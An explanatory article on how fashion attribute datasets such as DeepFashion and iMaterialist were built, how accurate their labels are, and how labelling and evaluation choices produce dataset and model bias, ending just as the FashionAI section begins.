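# Fashion attribute datasets (DeepFashion, iMaterialist, FashionAI): how they were built and what that implies for model bias

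## What is a fashion attribute dataset, and what does bias mean for one?

A fashion attribute dataset is a large collection of clothing photographs labelled with properties of the garments, such as neckline, fabric, pattern and sleeve length. Computer vision researchers use these datasets to train and compare models that recognise clothes. *Smart Fashion*, a survey of AI in the clothing industry (Mohammadi and Kalhor, 2021), lists 86 public fashion datasets. DeepFashion, iMaterialist and FashionAI are among the largest with detailed attributes. Their makers obtained the labels in quite different ways, and much of the bias discussed below depends on how they did so.

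### One photograph of a dress

The simplest label for a photo of a long-sleeved floral dress is its category, or type of garment, which here is *dress*. An item usually has one category but can have many attributes, which are properties such as floral, long-sleeved, cotton or knee-length. The label scheme is the set of permitted categories and attributes, with their definitions and the relations between them. The scheme's designers have to decide where one label stops and the next begins. DeepFashion's public release labels sundresses, shirtdresses, nightdresses and even capes as *dress*, according to MMFashion's *ATTR DATASET*, a guide to the release's files. iMaterialist treats garment type as one of eight groups of attributes.

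The guide also lists the picture's other annotations. A bounding box gives two corners of a rectangle around the dress. Each attribute is coded 1 for present, −1 for absent or 0 for unknown. A dress also has eight landmarks, or key points, at the left and right ends of the collar, sleeves, waistline and hem, and each is marked as visible, hidden or outside the frame.

Landmarks help a great deal in predicting attributes. *Fashion Landmark Detection in the Wild* (2016) tested this on 10,000 DeepFashion images and 50 attributes. With features from the whole image, on average 27% of the true attributes appeared among the model's five best guesses. This rose to 53% with a hand-drawn bounding box and 73% with features from around the landmarks.

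Some datasets also include a mask, which marks every pixel of the dress. The original DeepFashion had no masks and labelled at most one garment per image, so if the woman wears a cardigan over her dress, one of the two gets no category. *DeepFashion2* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) added masks and labelled up to seven garments per image. Both datasets also pair photographs of the same item, such as a shop's picture of the dress and a buyer's snapshot of it. DeepFashion2 has 873,000 such pairs.

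### What the models do in shops

The pairs are there for search by photograph. A shopper takes a picture of a dress and wants the same dress, or something close to it, from a shop's catalogue. The shopper's picture may have bad light and a cluttered background, while the catalogue's picture has neither. Huang, Feris and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-domain Image Retrieval with a Dual Attribute-aware Ranking Network*, trained a model on sets of three pictures: a shopper's photograph *a*, a shop photograph *b* of the same garment, and a shop photograph *c* of a different one. The training penalty was

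max(0, m + d(a, b) − d(a, c)),

where d is the distance between the model's numerical descriptions of two pictures and m is a margin of 0.3. The penalty disappears only once the wrong garment lies farther away than the right one by at least the margin. The model learned to predict attributes at the same time. Its top-20 retrieval accuracy, the share of searches with a correct result among the first 20, was 57.0%, against 26.8% for features from a network without this training.

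In catalogue tagging, a model predicts a garment's attributes from a seller's photograph, and shoppers can then filter by them. Small differences between attributes may matter to a buyer, and Visipedia's *imat fashion comp*, the repository for iMaterialist, gives royal blue and turquoise as an example. eBay's *ModaNet* describes a prototype that finds each garment's mask in a street photograph, averages the colour of its pixels and converts the average into a colour name.

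Recommendation uses the same attributes to choose what to show next. *Describing Clothing by Semantic Attributes* (Chen, Gallagher and Girod, 2012) proposed working out how people dress from their photo collections and suggesting purchases to match. *FashionAI* (Zou, Kong and colleagues, 2019) used landmarks to assemble outfits, setting the scale by the distance between the armpits and attaching a skirt at the waist points. Mohammadi and Kalhor point out that virtual try-on, which draws a garment onto a picture of the shopper, may combine several such steps. A mistake about where a sleeve ends can then presumably appear in the finished picture.

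### The main datasets

Chen and colleagues built a small, carefully labelled dataset of 1,856 photographs, mostly of pedestrians, from Flickr and the fashion blog The Sartorialist. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, chose a value for each of 26 attributes. Six workers labelled every image, and an answer counted only if at least five agreed. They disagreed surprisingly often. For example, enough workers agreed on whether the garment had a collar in only 1,462 of the images. Some attributes were also very rare. Only 69 images counted as floral, and the team dropped "contains logo" for lack of examples.

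Hiring six workers per image is expensive for a dataset of hundreds of thousands of images. Huang and colleagues collected 453,983 shop photographs for DARN, the dataset behind their search model, and extracted the attributes from the surrounding text. For *DeepFashion*, in 2016, Liu, Luo and colleagues hired annotators to label the categories but took the attribute labels from metadata. A computer assigned a label whenever the word occurred in the text that came with the image.

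Later teams put more human work into the attributes. For *The iMaterialist Fashion Attribute Dataset*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2019) started from tags that people had already given to products on the shopping platform Wish. Zou and colleagues had experts train and check crowd workers. For *Fashionpedia*, Jia, Shi and colleagues (2020) split the job between crowd workers, who drew masks, and fashion experts, who chose attributes.

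The figures below come from each dataset's own paper.

| Dataset | Year | Image source | Images | Label scheme | Who labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing Attributes Dataset | 2012 | The Sartorialist, Flickr | 1,856 | 26 attributes | Six crowd workers per image |
| DARN | 2015 | Shopping and customer review sites | 453,983 shop images; 91,390 shop–buyer pairs | 179 attribute values in 9 groups | Software, from shop text |
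| DeepFashion | 2016 | Forever21, Mogujie, Google Images | Over 800,000 | 50 categories, 1,000 attributes | Annotators (category); software, with quick human screening (attributes) |
| iMaterialist | 2018 | Wish | 1,062,550 | 228 attributes in 8 groups | Human taggers; two or three further labellers for validation and test images |
| FashionAI | 2018 | Online shops | 357,000 | 245 attribute values, 6 categories | Crowd workers, with expert checks |
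| DeepFashion2 | 2019 | DeepFashion, shopping sites | 491,000 | 13 categories | Annotators |
| Fashionpedia | 2020 | Flickr, free-licence photo sites | 48,825 | 46 categories and garment parts, 294 attributes | 28 crowd workers (masks), 15 experts (attributes) |

The dataset a paper describes often differs from the one other researchers can download, so these sizes need some care. Zou and colleagues describe 245 attribute values, but their 2018 release had 54 labels on 324,000 images. The DeepFashion paper gives 63,720 images for its category and attribute benchmark, whereas *A Deep-Learning-Based Fashion Attributes Detection Model* (2018) counts 289,222 in the subset it used. Comparison tables can also confuse readers, as when the one in the DeepFashion paper lists DARN at 182,780 images, which is exactly twice the number of pairs in DARN and leaves out most of the shop photographs.

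### How researchers score the models

Choosing one category for a dress is single-label classification. Choosing all the attributes that apply is multi-label classification, and it amounts to a separate yes-or-no decision for every attribute in the scheme. Each decision can go wrong in two directions. Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the true labels that the model finds. With TP for true positives, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives:

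precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either of them is low. There are two common ways to calculate a single F1 score for many attributes. Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all attributes and computes F1 once. Macro-F1 computes F1 for each attribute (or, in some papers, each field of attributes) and averages the scores.

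Take 100 photographs of dresses, of which 80 are sleeveless and 5 have a Peter Pan collar, and suppose a model does this:

| | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeveless | 76 | 4 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Peter Pan collar | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Both, pooled | 77 | 5 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Micro-F1 is 0.92, but macro-F1, the average of 0.95 and 0.29, is only 0.62. If the model stopped predicting Peter Pan collars, micro-F1 would barely change, while macro-F1 would fall to 0.48. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) reports a similar gap for a real classifier of Reuters news stories. The classifier relied heavily on one very common topic and scored 41.6 out of 100 on micro-F1 but 10.9 on macro-F1.

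*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) shows that a model that has learned nothing useful about a rare label maximises macro-F1 by giving that label to everything. Labelling all 100 dresses as having a Peter Pan collar would give an F1 of about 0.10 for that attribute, compared with zero for never predicting it.

The DeepFashion benchmark instead uses top-k recall, the share of an image's true labels that appear among the model's k highest-scoring predictions. Liu and colleagues' model reached 45.5% at k = 3 and 54.6% at k = 5. This measure does not penalize wrong guesses within the top k, and a correct guess does not count if nobody recorded the label. An image with eight true labels also cannot score above 5/8 when k is 5.

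Guo and colleagues took the top eight predictions for each iMaterialist image and computed micro precision, recall and F1. Their best model got 60.7%, 60.5% and 60.6% on the validation images. The scores are nearly equal mainly because every image gets eight predictions and the validation images have eight true labels on average, so precision and recall divide the same number of hits by almost the same total. These scores also reflect common attributes far more than rare ones. iMaterialist has a long tail of attributes with few examples. Of its labels, 31 have fewer than 500 training images each, while 88 have more than 10,000.

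### Four senses of bias

*Bias* has at least four meanings here, and an argument that starts with one of them can easily end with another.

Unequal coverage means that a dataset represents some people, garments, regions or kinds of photograph much better than others. FashionAI covers only women's clothing. With the right annotations, anyone can measure unequal coverage by counting, without training a model. *REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that looks for imbalances in the objects, people and places in an image collection and leaves the user to judge which ones are a problem. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) treats the coverage of objects and concepts as entirely separate from social fairness.

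Systematic label errors are mistakes in the labels of a dataset's pictures that go in the same direction each time, whereas occasional random mistakes mostly add noise. If labels come from product text, an attribute that is visible in the picture but that the seller never mentioned can go unlabeled, and training then treats it as absent. Web text also brings in words that don't describe clothing. *A Deep-Learning-Based Fashion Attributes Detection Model* removed 45 unclear attributes from DeepFashion, including "girl" and "please". Because such errors can occur even in a perfectly balanced dataset, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) tests label bias and underrepresentation separately.

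A model relies on a misleading cue when it predicts a label from something that merely tends to accompany that label. *ViG-Bias* (2024) describes the model as learning to use the accompanying attribute in place of the label's real features, and then doing badly on examples that lack that attribute. Many clothing attributes appear together in this way. In the data of Chen and colleagues, only one person wears a necktie without a collar, so a model that tagged a collar wherever it saw a tie would almost never be wrong. When the cue is another attribute, this is called co-occurrence bias.

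Unequal performance across groups is a property of a trained model, and testing for it means running the model on images from each group and comparing the errors. The groups can be people, garments or types of photograph. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) recounts a well-known case in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested popular systems that classify gender from faces. The systems were much less accurate for dark-skinned people than for light-skinned people, and did worst on dark-skinned women. The likely reason was a lack of dark-skinned faces in the training data.

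Unequal coverage of groups in the training pictures does not by itself prove that a model will perform unequally across them. *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues, 2021) found less bias after training on African faces alone than after training on a racially balanced set. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that equal numbers may also fail to give equal results, because one group can be harder to learn than another.

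How much a shortage matters also depends on the task. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* notes that representative data matters less when the link between features and outcomes is similar across groups. A long sleeve ends at the wrist whoever wears it, so a sleeve-length model might work well across groups of wearers, but a colour model that has to distinguish beige cloth from skin might not. Both guesses still need to be tested.

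Poor coverage in a test set makes bias harder to measure. If a test set has 40 photographs of a group and a model gets 80% of them right, the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, which is enough to hide a sizeable gap in accuracy between that group and others.

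## How was DeepFashion built, and how accurate are its labels?

DeepFashion started out as about 2.6 million photographs from two shopping sites and Google Images. Liu and colleagues kept roughly 800,000 of them.

### Collecting the photographs

The shopping sites supplied 1,320,078 images of 391,482 items. Forever21, an American fast-fashion chain, had four or five of its own photographs of each item, showing different poses and angles. Mogujie, a Chinese shopping platform, also had customers' photographs of the same garments, which gave the team its pairs of shop and customer photographs.

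To search Google Images, the team took product names, such as "animal print dress", from the catalogues of several online retailers and used them as 12,654 different queries. The searches returned 1,273,150 images from blogs, forums and other sites, and the team saved the text that accompanied each one.

To find duplicates, the team compared numerical descriptions of the images produced by AlexNet, an image-recognition network. Annotators then removed pictures that were low-resolution, poor in quality, or mainly of something other than clothes. About 31% of the downloaded images remained. The team also discarded images with too little text, because the attributes came from the text. Garments that sellers had barely described were therefore less likely to get into DeepFashion.

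In *Leveraging Weakly Annotated Data for Fashion Image Retrieval and Label Prediction*, Corbière, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2017) tested how well their model could search DeepFashion's in-shop pictures for other photographs of the same garment. The model had a correct result among the first 20 in 78.1% of searches with whole photographs, but in only 64.0% with pictures cropped to the garment. They suspected that the person modelling a shirt often wears the same trousers and shoes in all of the shop's photographs of it, so the rest of the outfit helps to identify the shirt. The outfit would not help in this way if the search started from a shopper's own photograph.

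### From product names to a label scheme

The search queries also supplied the label scheme. Most of them consisted of an adjective and a noun. The nouns became the 50 categories. The team then merged the adjectives and kept the 1,000 most frequent as attributes, so "animal print dress" contributed the category *dress* and the attribute *animal print*. They sorted the attributes into five groups:

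| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Texture | palm, colorblock |
| Fabric | leather, tweed |
| Shape | crop, midi |
| Part | fringed hem |
| Style | Mickey, baseball |

So a word became an attribute if retailers used it often enough in product names, even if it described nothing visible or meant the same as another of the 1,000 attributes. This explains how "girl" and "please" could end up on the list. Retailers also choose words that help sell a garment, and they have little reason to mention its ordinary features.

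Zou and colleagues, who built FashionAI, criticised DeepFashion's attributes as a marketing vocabulary. They counted 216 attributes in the "part" group, including 49 for the collar area, but found that common designs such as the rib collar were missing. Other attributes mixed two properties, as in "print v-neck" and "fitted v-neck". A model trained on these attributes has an output for fitted V-necks but none for rib collars, however many rib collars appear in its training pictures.

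Retailers' words were still useful for training. Liu and colleagues trained their model, FashionNet, with 100, 500 and all 1,000 attributes. The share of images whose correct category was among the model's top five predictions rose from 70.6% to 77.4% and then to 90.2%. The additional attributes, though imperfect, evidently helped the model recognize types of garment.

### People for categories, software for attributes

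Liu and colleagues had professional annotators choose each image's category, which was feasible because there were only 50 categories and each image had at most one. For labels assigned by hand, they compared answers from two annotators. The two disagreed on about 0.5% of samples, which then went to a third annotator.

The DeepFashion team used software to match a list of 1,000 attributes against each image's metadata, which came from Google or the shopping site. Annotators then quickly looked through the images matched to each attribute and removed those that did not show it. Labelling all 800,000 images by hand would have required 800 million yes-or-no decisions.

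Screening by annotators could reduce false labels but not missing ones, because annotators checking an attribute saw only images that already had that label. Suppose a seller described a sleeveless striped dress with no flowers as a "floral midi dress". The software would label it *floral* and *midi*. An annotator could remove *floral*, but nobody would add *sleeveless*.

In arguing that their own labels were better, Guo and colleagues wrote in their iMaterialist paper that DeepFashion's labels came from web metadata and were not post-processed. This conflicts with Liu and colleagues' own account of screening the labels. It is also wrong about the categories, which both Liu and colleagues and Ge and colleagues attribute to human annotators. Guo and colleagues may have had a point about the quality of the attribute labels, since Liu and colleagues call the screening "fast" and don't say how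 many labels it removed.

### How many of the labels are right?

Liu and colleagues reported on their conference poster that 97.0% of the positive attribute labels they checked and 99.4% of the negative ones were correct. They did not explain there how they chose which labels to check.

The 99.4% sounds excellent, but nearly all of the labels are negative. Corbière and colleagues counted an average of 3.38 attributes per image in the public release, which leaves about 996.6 that the image supposedly lacks. If the poster's percentages hold for an average image, then:

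correctly recorded attributes = 3.38 × 0.970 ≈ 3.3

missing attributes = 996.6 × 0.006 ≈ 6.0

share of true attributes recorded = 3.3 / (3.3 + 6.0) ≈ 35%

Even by DeepFashion's makers' own figures, an image's labels may omit roughly two thirds of the attributes that apply to it. Marking every attribute absent on every image would be right about 99.1% of the time.

This is a rough estimate. It would change if the team had checked unusually easy or difficult negative labels, or if many supposed negatives were really coded as unknown. Some of the missing labels would also be near-duplicates, such as *striped* on a dress already labelled *stripe*. But a 0.6% error rate is not negligible when it applies to almost 1,000 labels per image.

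Zou and colleagues checked one attribute more closely: "A-line", a shape that widens towards the hem. They found that 59 of DeepFashion's 1,000 attributes belonged to it. These had 3,301 images in total, about 56 per attribute, and only 2,569 of the images (77.8%) had a correct label. Elsewhere in the list, the team found duplicates, including "mock", "mock neck" and "mock-neck".

The two results are compatible if A-line labels are much less accurate than the 97.0% average. That seems plausible, because there is no sharp boundary between a slightly flared skirt and a straight one, so two people might label the same skirt differently. Zou and colleagues also judged the images by their own idea of what A-line means, and they had an interest in finding errors because they were presenting FashionAI as a better alternative to DeepFashion. Their 77.8% figure is good evidence of a problem with A-line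 labels, but it covers only one shape and cannot give an error rate for the whole dataset.

Both checks of positive labels also leave out missing labels. If a seller never called an A-line dress "A-line", the dress was not among the 3,301 images, so its missing label could not lower the score.

### What top-k recall can and cannot show

Because so many labels are missing, precision would be misleading. A model that correctly tagged the dress in the earlier example as sleeveless would be marked wrong. Top-k recall doesn't directly penalize correct tags that are missing from the labels, so it is a reasonable choice for DeepFashion.

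Top-k recall still penalises models indirectly, because correct predictions that are missing from the labels take up places in the top k. By the estimate above, an image has about nine true attributes, of which three are recorded. A model that identified all nine without error, but ranked them randomly because it could not predict which ones the seller had mentioned, would have a top-5 recall of about 52% and a top-3 recall of about 31%.

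FashionNet scored 54.6% and 45.5%, so at k = 3 it did much better than this perfect observer. If the poster's figures are about right, FashionNet must have learned something about which attributes sellers tend to mention, as well as which are visible. Both kinds of knowledge raise its score, and the benchmark doesn't measure them separately.

Top-k recall also doesn't show how often a model is wrong. *A Deep-Learning-Based Fashion Attributes Detection Model*, a class project at Cornell University, counted every attribute that scored above 0.5 as a prediction. On 2,094 DeepFashion test images, the more precise of its two working versions found 21% of the recorded attributes, but only 9% of its predictions matched a recorded label. The students considered their model's performance poor, but some of the other 91% of predictions were probably correct attributes that nobody had recorded, and the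 labels don't show how many.

### Merging the duplicates

The Cornell students had cleaned the attribute list before training. They removed unclear words and merged synonyms such as "geo", "geo print" and "abstract geo", which left 544 of the 1,000 attributes. They also removed bounding boxes with implausible shapes or tiny areas, but they could not fix incorrect labels, such as skirts labelled as dresses.

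In *Improving the Annotation of DeepFashion Images for Fine-grained Attribute Recognition*, Zakizadeh, Sasdelli and colleagues (2018) cut the list much further. They treated each category separately and found by experiment that their network needed at least 6,000 images to learn a category's attributes. Only nine of the 50 categories had that many: dress, tee, blouse, shorts, tank, skirt, cardigan, sweater and top. Another 35 had a few hundred images or fewer.

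Many attributes were also useless within a given category. For example, 310 of the 1,000 never occurred on a cardigan. The team dropped attributes that appeared on less than about 2% of a category's images, then removed images with no attributes left. This reduced the nine categories from 152,789 images to 131,517. After the team merged duplicate attributes, each category had between 23 (tees) and 36 (cardigans).

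They trained a model on each category before and after the merging, and measured average precision. This ranks images by the model's score for an attribute, and it is close to 1 if the images with that label come first. Some of the results were:

| Category | Duplicate labels | Before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tee | print / printed | 0.49 / 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Tee | stripe / striped | 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.75 |
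| Dress | stripe / striped | 0.33 / 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Sweater | crop / cropped | 0.10 / 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Cardigan | fringe / fringed | 0.18 / 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Skirt | dot / polkadot | 0.39 / 0.53 | 0.53 |

The 0.06 for *printed* is low because the model had to predict whether each seller wrote "printed" or "print", and the picture contains little information about that. It doesn't mean that the model failed to recognize prints on T-shirts.

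The merging changed the test labels as well as the training labels, so the scores rose partly because the marking was fairer. A merged label is also more common than either original, which makes a high average precision easier to reach. The gains across all attributes were smaller, between 0.01 and 0.04 per category on a related measure based on ranking each image's attributes.

Zakizadeh and colleagues edited the list of labels and applied the new list to the old annotations, though people often call this kind of work re-annotation. Merging *stripe* with *striped*, for example, could not add the label to a striped dress if the seller never mentioned stripes.

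### Different versions under one name

Researchers who say they used DeepFashion may have used quite different sets of images and labels. According to *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021), a replication study, the public category and attribute benchmark has 289,222 images instead of the paper's 63,720, with 209,222 for training, 40,000 for validation and 40,000 for testing. Guo and colleagues' table lists only the 209,222. The table also gives 46 categories instead of the paper's 50 because, as MMFashion's guide explains, the release merges four of them into *dress*.

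The benchmark for finding shop photographs of the same item changed too. It had 54,642 images of 11,735 items in the paper, but Liu and colleagues' download page lists 52,712 images of 7,982 items.

These differences make scores harder to compare. Corbière and colleagues, who describe the 289,222-image release, list their results beside FashionNet's from the original paper. Their model did better on texture, with a top-5 recall of 63.2% against 49.5%, and on shape, with 59.5% against 48.6%, but over all attributes it scored 30.4% against FashionNet's 54.6%.

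Their model's overall recall of 30.4% is lower than its score on any of the five groups, the worst of which was 38.3%. Overall recall should normally lie between the group scores. They probably ranked attributes within each group for the group scores and ranked all 1,000 together for the overall one. FashionNet's overall score does lie between its group scores, so the original team may have ranked attributes differently. The images and the scoring may both differ between the two rows of the table, so it is difficult to say which model was better.

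In May 2020, MMLab, the research group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong that distributes DeepFashion, added new fine-grained attribute annotations to the category and attribute benchmark. Later papers may therefore use either the original 1,000 attributes or the newer annotations.

### Fashion IQ and the inherited vocabulary

Other datasets adopted DeepFashion's attribute list. *Fashion IQ* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset of 77,684 images of dresses, shirts, and tops and tees for conversational search, in which a shopper looks at a result and describes how the desired garment differs from it. Crowd workers wrote these descriptions, but Wu and colleagues used DeepFashion's 1,000 attribute words and its method to label the images. An image got a label if the word appeared at least once in the product's title, summary or description.

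The Fashion IQ paper notes that its word-matched labels could be noisy or incomplete, and it uses DeepFashion again to clean them. It describes training a network to predict DeepFashion's attributes, then adjusting the last layer on the word-matched labels, separately for each of the three garment types. The network's eight highest-scoring attributes for each image then replaced the raw labels.

If the network has learned from other pictures what stripes look like, it can label a striped shirt whose seller forgot to mention them. But it can only choose from DeepFashion's list of attributes, and it learned from labels in which *print* and *printed* were separate attributes and many visible features counted as absent. Every garment also gets exactly eight attributes, whether it is a plain white T-shirt or an embroidered dress, so some of the T-shirt's eight are likely to be wrong or to repeat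 each other.

Wu and colleagues tested whether attributes improved search, using a second model to simulate the shopper. After five rounds of conversation, the desired dress was among the first ten results in 46.3% of searches with attributes and 41.4% without. For tops and tees the figures were 35.9% and 33.5%, and for shirts there was almost no difference. Attributes predicted by such a network can therefore be useful for search, but this does not show that they are accurate enough to serve as the correct answers when testing another model. Such a test would measure how well that model matches the output of a network trained on DeepFashion.

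### DeepFashion2 and DeepFashion-MultiModal

For DeepFashion2, Ge and colleagues kept only the images from DeepFashion's consumer-to-shop pairs and collected many more from shops and customers. They found DeepFashion's 50 categories too ambiguous to label reliably, because annotators had trouble telling a cardigan from a coat, or joggers from sweatpants. Half of the categories also had less than 0.5% of the images each. Ge and colleagues therefore grouped the 50 categories into 13.

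DeepFashion2 also replaced DeepFashion's bounding boxes, which came from the positions of the landmarks and were often inaccurate. Annotators drew new boxes by hand, marked more detailed landmarks, and corrected masks that software had generated from the garments' outlines. However, DeepFashion2 has no counterpart to DeepFashion's 1,000 attributes. It records differences in colour, print or logo between versions of the same garment, but doesn't label necklines or fabrics.

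DeepFashion-MultiModal has hand-made attribute labels. In *Text2Human*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2022) set out to generate pictures of people from descriptions of their clothes. They needed detailed labels for the shape and texture of garments, which they said existing datasets, including DeepFashion, lacked. Ziwei Liu, the first author of the DeepFashion paper, was on the team.

One dataset derived from DeepFashion consists of good-quality, full-body pictures selected from a high-resolution version of the original. People labelled the clothes and drew masks, while software estimated the poses. *Multimodal Benchmarking and Recommendation of Text-to-Image Generation Models* (2025) reports that the dataset has 44,096 images and lists sleeve length, neckline, fabric and colour among its labels.

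These labels no longer depend on what a seller happened to write. But the dataset is only about one eighteenth the size of the original, and it excludes the close-ups and poor-quality snapshots that a shopping search engine would have to handle.

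## How did iMaterialist, FashionAI and Fashionpedia try to improve the labels?

DeepFashion's attribute labels depended on what sellers wrote. iMaterialist, FashionAI and Fashionpedia aimed to have people choose the attributes instead. iMaterialist reused a shop's existing tags, which gave it a million labelled images. FashionAI and Fashionpedia gave new annotators detailed rules and ended up with fewer images but more careful labels.

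### iMaterialist and the tags from Wish

Wish had more than 50 million product images. Guo and colleagues collected over a million of these by sampling at random within each attribute, and took fewer where an attribute didn't have enough images. The dataset therefore doesn't show how common each kind of garment was on the site.

Wish's taggers had used what Guo and colleagues call an "organically grown taxonomy", presumably one that the shop had added tags to over the years as it needed them. Guo and colleagues translated these tags into the competition's own list. They also compared each image's tags with the product's title and description to find tags in the wrong group, which added tags that the human taggers had missed. Some of iMaterialist's labels therefore come from product metadata, like DeepFashion's, but they don't report how many.

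The abstract of the same paper describes each image as "annotated by experts", but the description of the method doesn't really support this. It says only that humans tagged the images, and it would be surprising if fashion experts had tagged a stock of 50 million. Guo and colleagues also write that experts "curated" the labels and that the eight groups came from professional definitions. Most likely, experts worked on the list of attributes and other people applied the tags.

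Yin Cui, Hartwig Adam and Serge Belongie worked on both the iMaterialist paper and Fashionpedia. Fashionpedia (Jia et al.) lists iMaterialist among the datasets whose attributes tend to be noisy, and traces the noise to annotations copied from product descriptions on shopping sites. This is hard to reconcile with the iMaterialist paper's description of a million images annotated by experts.

Some users didn't trust all the labels either. *FashionSearchNet-v2* (2021), which presents a search model that lets shoppers change one attribute of a garment, removed images with noisy labels and then selected 250,000 of the million for its experiments. Some of the rest may have been left out because a smaller dataset takes less computation to train on, so the reduction doesn't show how many labels were bad. The labels were still useful for training, as Guo and colleagues found that models trained first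 on iMaterialist did better on two other clothing datasets.

Entrants in the 2018 competition had little chance to check the labels. Visipedia released them as ID numbers without names, so that nobody could label the test images by hand. An entrant might learn that a picture had labels 12 and 66, but not that one of them meant *striped*. The format also doesn't distinguish a garment without stripes from one whose stripes nobody tagged, because the number for *striped* is missing in both cases. DeepFashion's release does have separate codes for absent and unknown.

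Guo and colleagues removed exact duplicates but chose a fast method over a thorough one, so mirrored, cropped and recoloured copies remain. If copies of the same photograph are in both the training and test sets, the test is somewhat easier than it appears.

### From 242 attributes to 228

The original Wish tags had 242 attributes in nine groups. Guo and colleagues first deleted the size group, because they considered its five attributes ("longsize", "onesize", "short", "KneeLength" and "PlusSize") ambiguous and hard to tell apart by eye. They also removed broad concepts such as *top*, *pant*, *shirt*, *sweater* and *bra*, because a top can also be a polo shirt or a vest, and they didn't want attributes in the same group to overlap. The final set has 228 attributes, so they must have removed nine of these broad concepts.

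Their reason for deleting the size group makes sense for "onesize", which describes the sizes on sale and can't be seen in a photograph, but it is much weaker for "KneeLength". Fractal's *AI's apparel eye* (2018) describes a team from an analytics company that came 30th out of 2,950 contestants in FashionAI's own competition. The team's model correctly identified 93% of knee-length skirts, so knee length is evidently visible enough if annotators have a clear definition of it. Without the size group, iMaterialist has no group of attributes for the length of a dress or skirt.

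The removal of "PlusSize" is harder to judge. Whether a garment comes in plus sizes depends on the shop's stock, and a picture of the garment on a hanger or a slim model won't show that. So Guo and colleagues had a fair reason not to ask models to predict the label, but they could have kept it for testing only. Deleting it meant nobody could use it to count the plus-size garments in iMaterialist or to test whether a model does worse on them.

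The team kept gender, with the attributes Male, Female and Neutral, but didn't define it. It could refer to the person in the photograph or to the shop's intended customers. "Neutral" makes more sense for the customers. In that case gender has much the same problem as "PlusSize", because nobody can see from a plain white T-shirt which department sells it.

Guo and colleagues' model nevertheless predicted gender very well, with a top-1 recall of 97.3%. It could have used the wearer's face, hair and body as well as the clothes, so this score doesn't show that clothes alone reveal gender. "Female" is also the most common label in the training set, so always guessing it would probably score quite well. Testing the model on garments without a wearer would help to separate these explanations. If the wearer matters a lot, a shop that used such a model to sort its clothes by gender would be sorting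 them partly by who wore them in the photos.

### Which attributes were easy to predict?

For top-1 recall, the model has a single guess, here presumably one for each group. The results differed widely:

| Group | Attributes | Training images with a label | Top-1 recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 105 | 90.2% | 58.5% |
| Colour | 21 | 46.1% | 48.3% |
| Gender | 3 | 92.3% | 97.3% |
| Material | 34 | 58.4% | 52.2% |
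| Neckline | 11 | 71.3% | 66.0% |
| Pattern | 28 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| Sleeve | 5 | 72.4% | 86.2% |
| Style | 21 | 60.3% | 28.8% |

The share of images with a gender label is uncertain, because Guo and colleagues give it as 92.3% in one place but write elsewhere that every image has one.

The recall figures aren't directly comparable, partly because guessing among three genders is easier than guessing among 105 categories. Training images with any colour label have 1.9 colour labels on average, so one guess per image could find at most about 52% of them. If the test images are similar, the colour recall of 48.3% is close to the best possible score.

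Recall for style is half that for category, even though style has only a fifth as many attributes. The style attributes include *asymmetric*, *summer*, *tunic*, *vintage retro* and *wrap*, which describe different things. A summer tunic with a wrap front could fit three of them, but Guo and colleagues allow each image only one style. If the tagger chose *summer* and the model chooses *wrap*, the model's answer counts as wrong even though the garment has a wrap front.

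The sleeve group has the same fault on a smaller scale. Its five attributes are *long sleeved*, *short sleeves*, *sleeveless*, *strapless* and *puff sleeves*, so someone tagging a long puff sleeve has to choose between its length and its shape. *Long sleeved* and *puff sleeves* evidently overlap, although Guo and colleagues write that the attributes left after the cleaning are mutually exclusive.

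Sampling by attribute still left a long tail, with fewer than 500 training images for 31 attributes and more than 10,000 for 88. The ten most common attributes are *female*, *long sleeved*, *round neck*, *black*, *sleeveless*, *male*, *white*, *V-neck*, *cotton* and *dresses*. Guo and colleagues reweighted the training penalty to correct for the imbalance and gained 0.7%, but on a score that hardly reflects the rarest attributes.

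### Are labels missing from the training images?

Guo and colleagues took more care with the validation and test images. Two people separately checked or relabelled each one, and a third decided when they disagreed. These labellers could also discard an image that didn't show a clear fashion item.

The validation images have eight labels on average, while the training images have 5.8. If the two sets contain similar pictures and the validation labels are complete and correct, then

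5.8 / 8 ≈ 73%

of the true labels are present in the training set, and about a quarter are missing.

This is suggestive, but other explanations are possible. The team sampled the training images attribute by attribute and the validation images at random, so the two sets may contain different kinds of garment. The labellers may also have added doubtful attributes. Discarded pictures can't explain much of the gap, because the team kept 9,897 of the original 10,000 validation images.

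The colour labels are stronger evidence. Every garment has a colour, but 53.9% of the training images, or about 546,000, have no colour label. Some of those garments may have had a colour that wasn't among the 21 on the list, but surely too few to explain the gap. Material is similar, with no label on 41.6% of the images. The low figure for patterns is weaker evidence, because many clothes have no pattern.

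To measure the problem properly, someone would have to give a random sample of the training images to the same kind of labellers and count the labels they added.

### FashionAI's tree of questions

Alibaba, the Chinese online shopping company, and the Hong Kong Polytechnic University created FashionAI. Alibaba Tech's *Artificial Intelligence Enters the Fashion World* (2018) describes how the two designed the label scheme together and had fashion experts review the labels.

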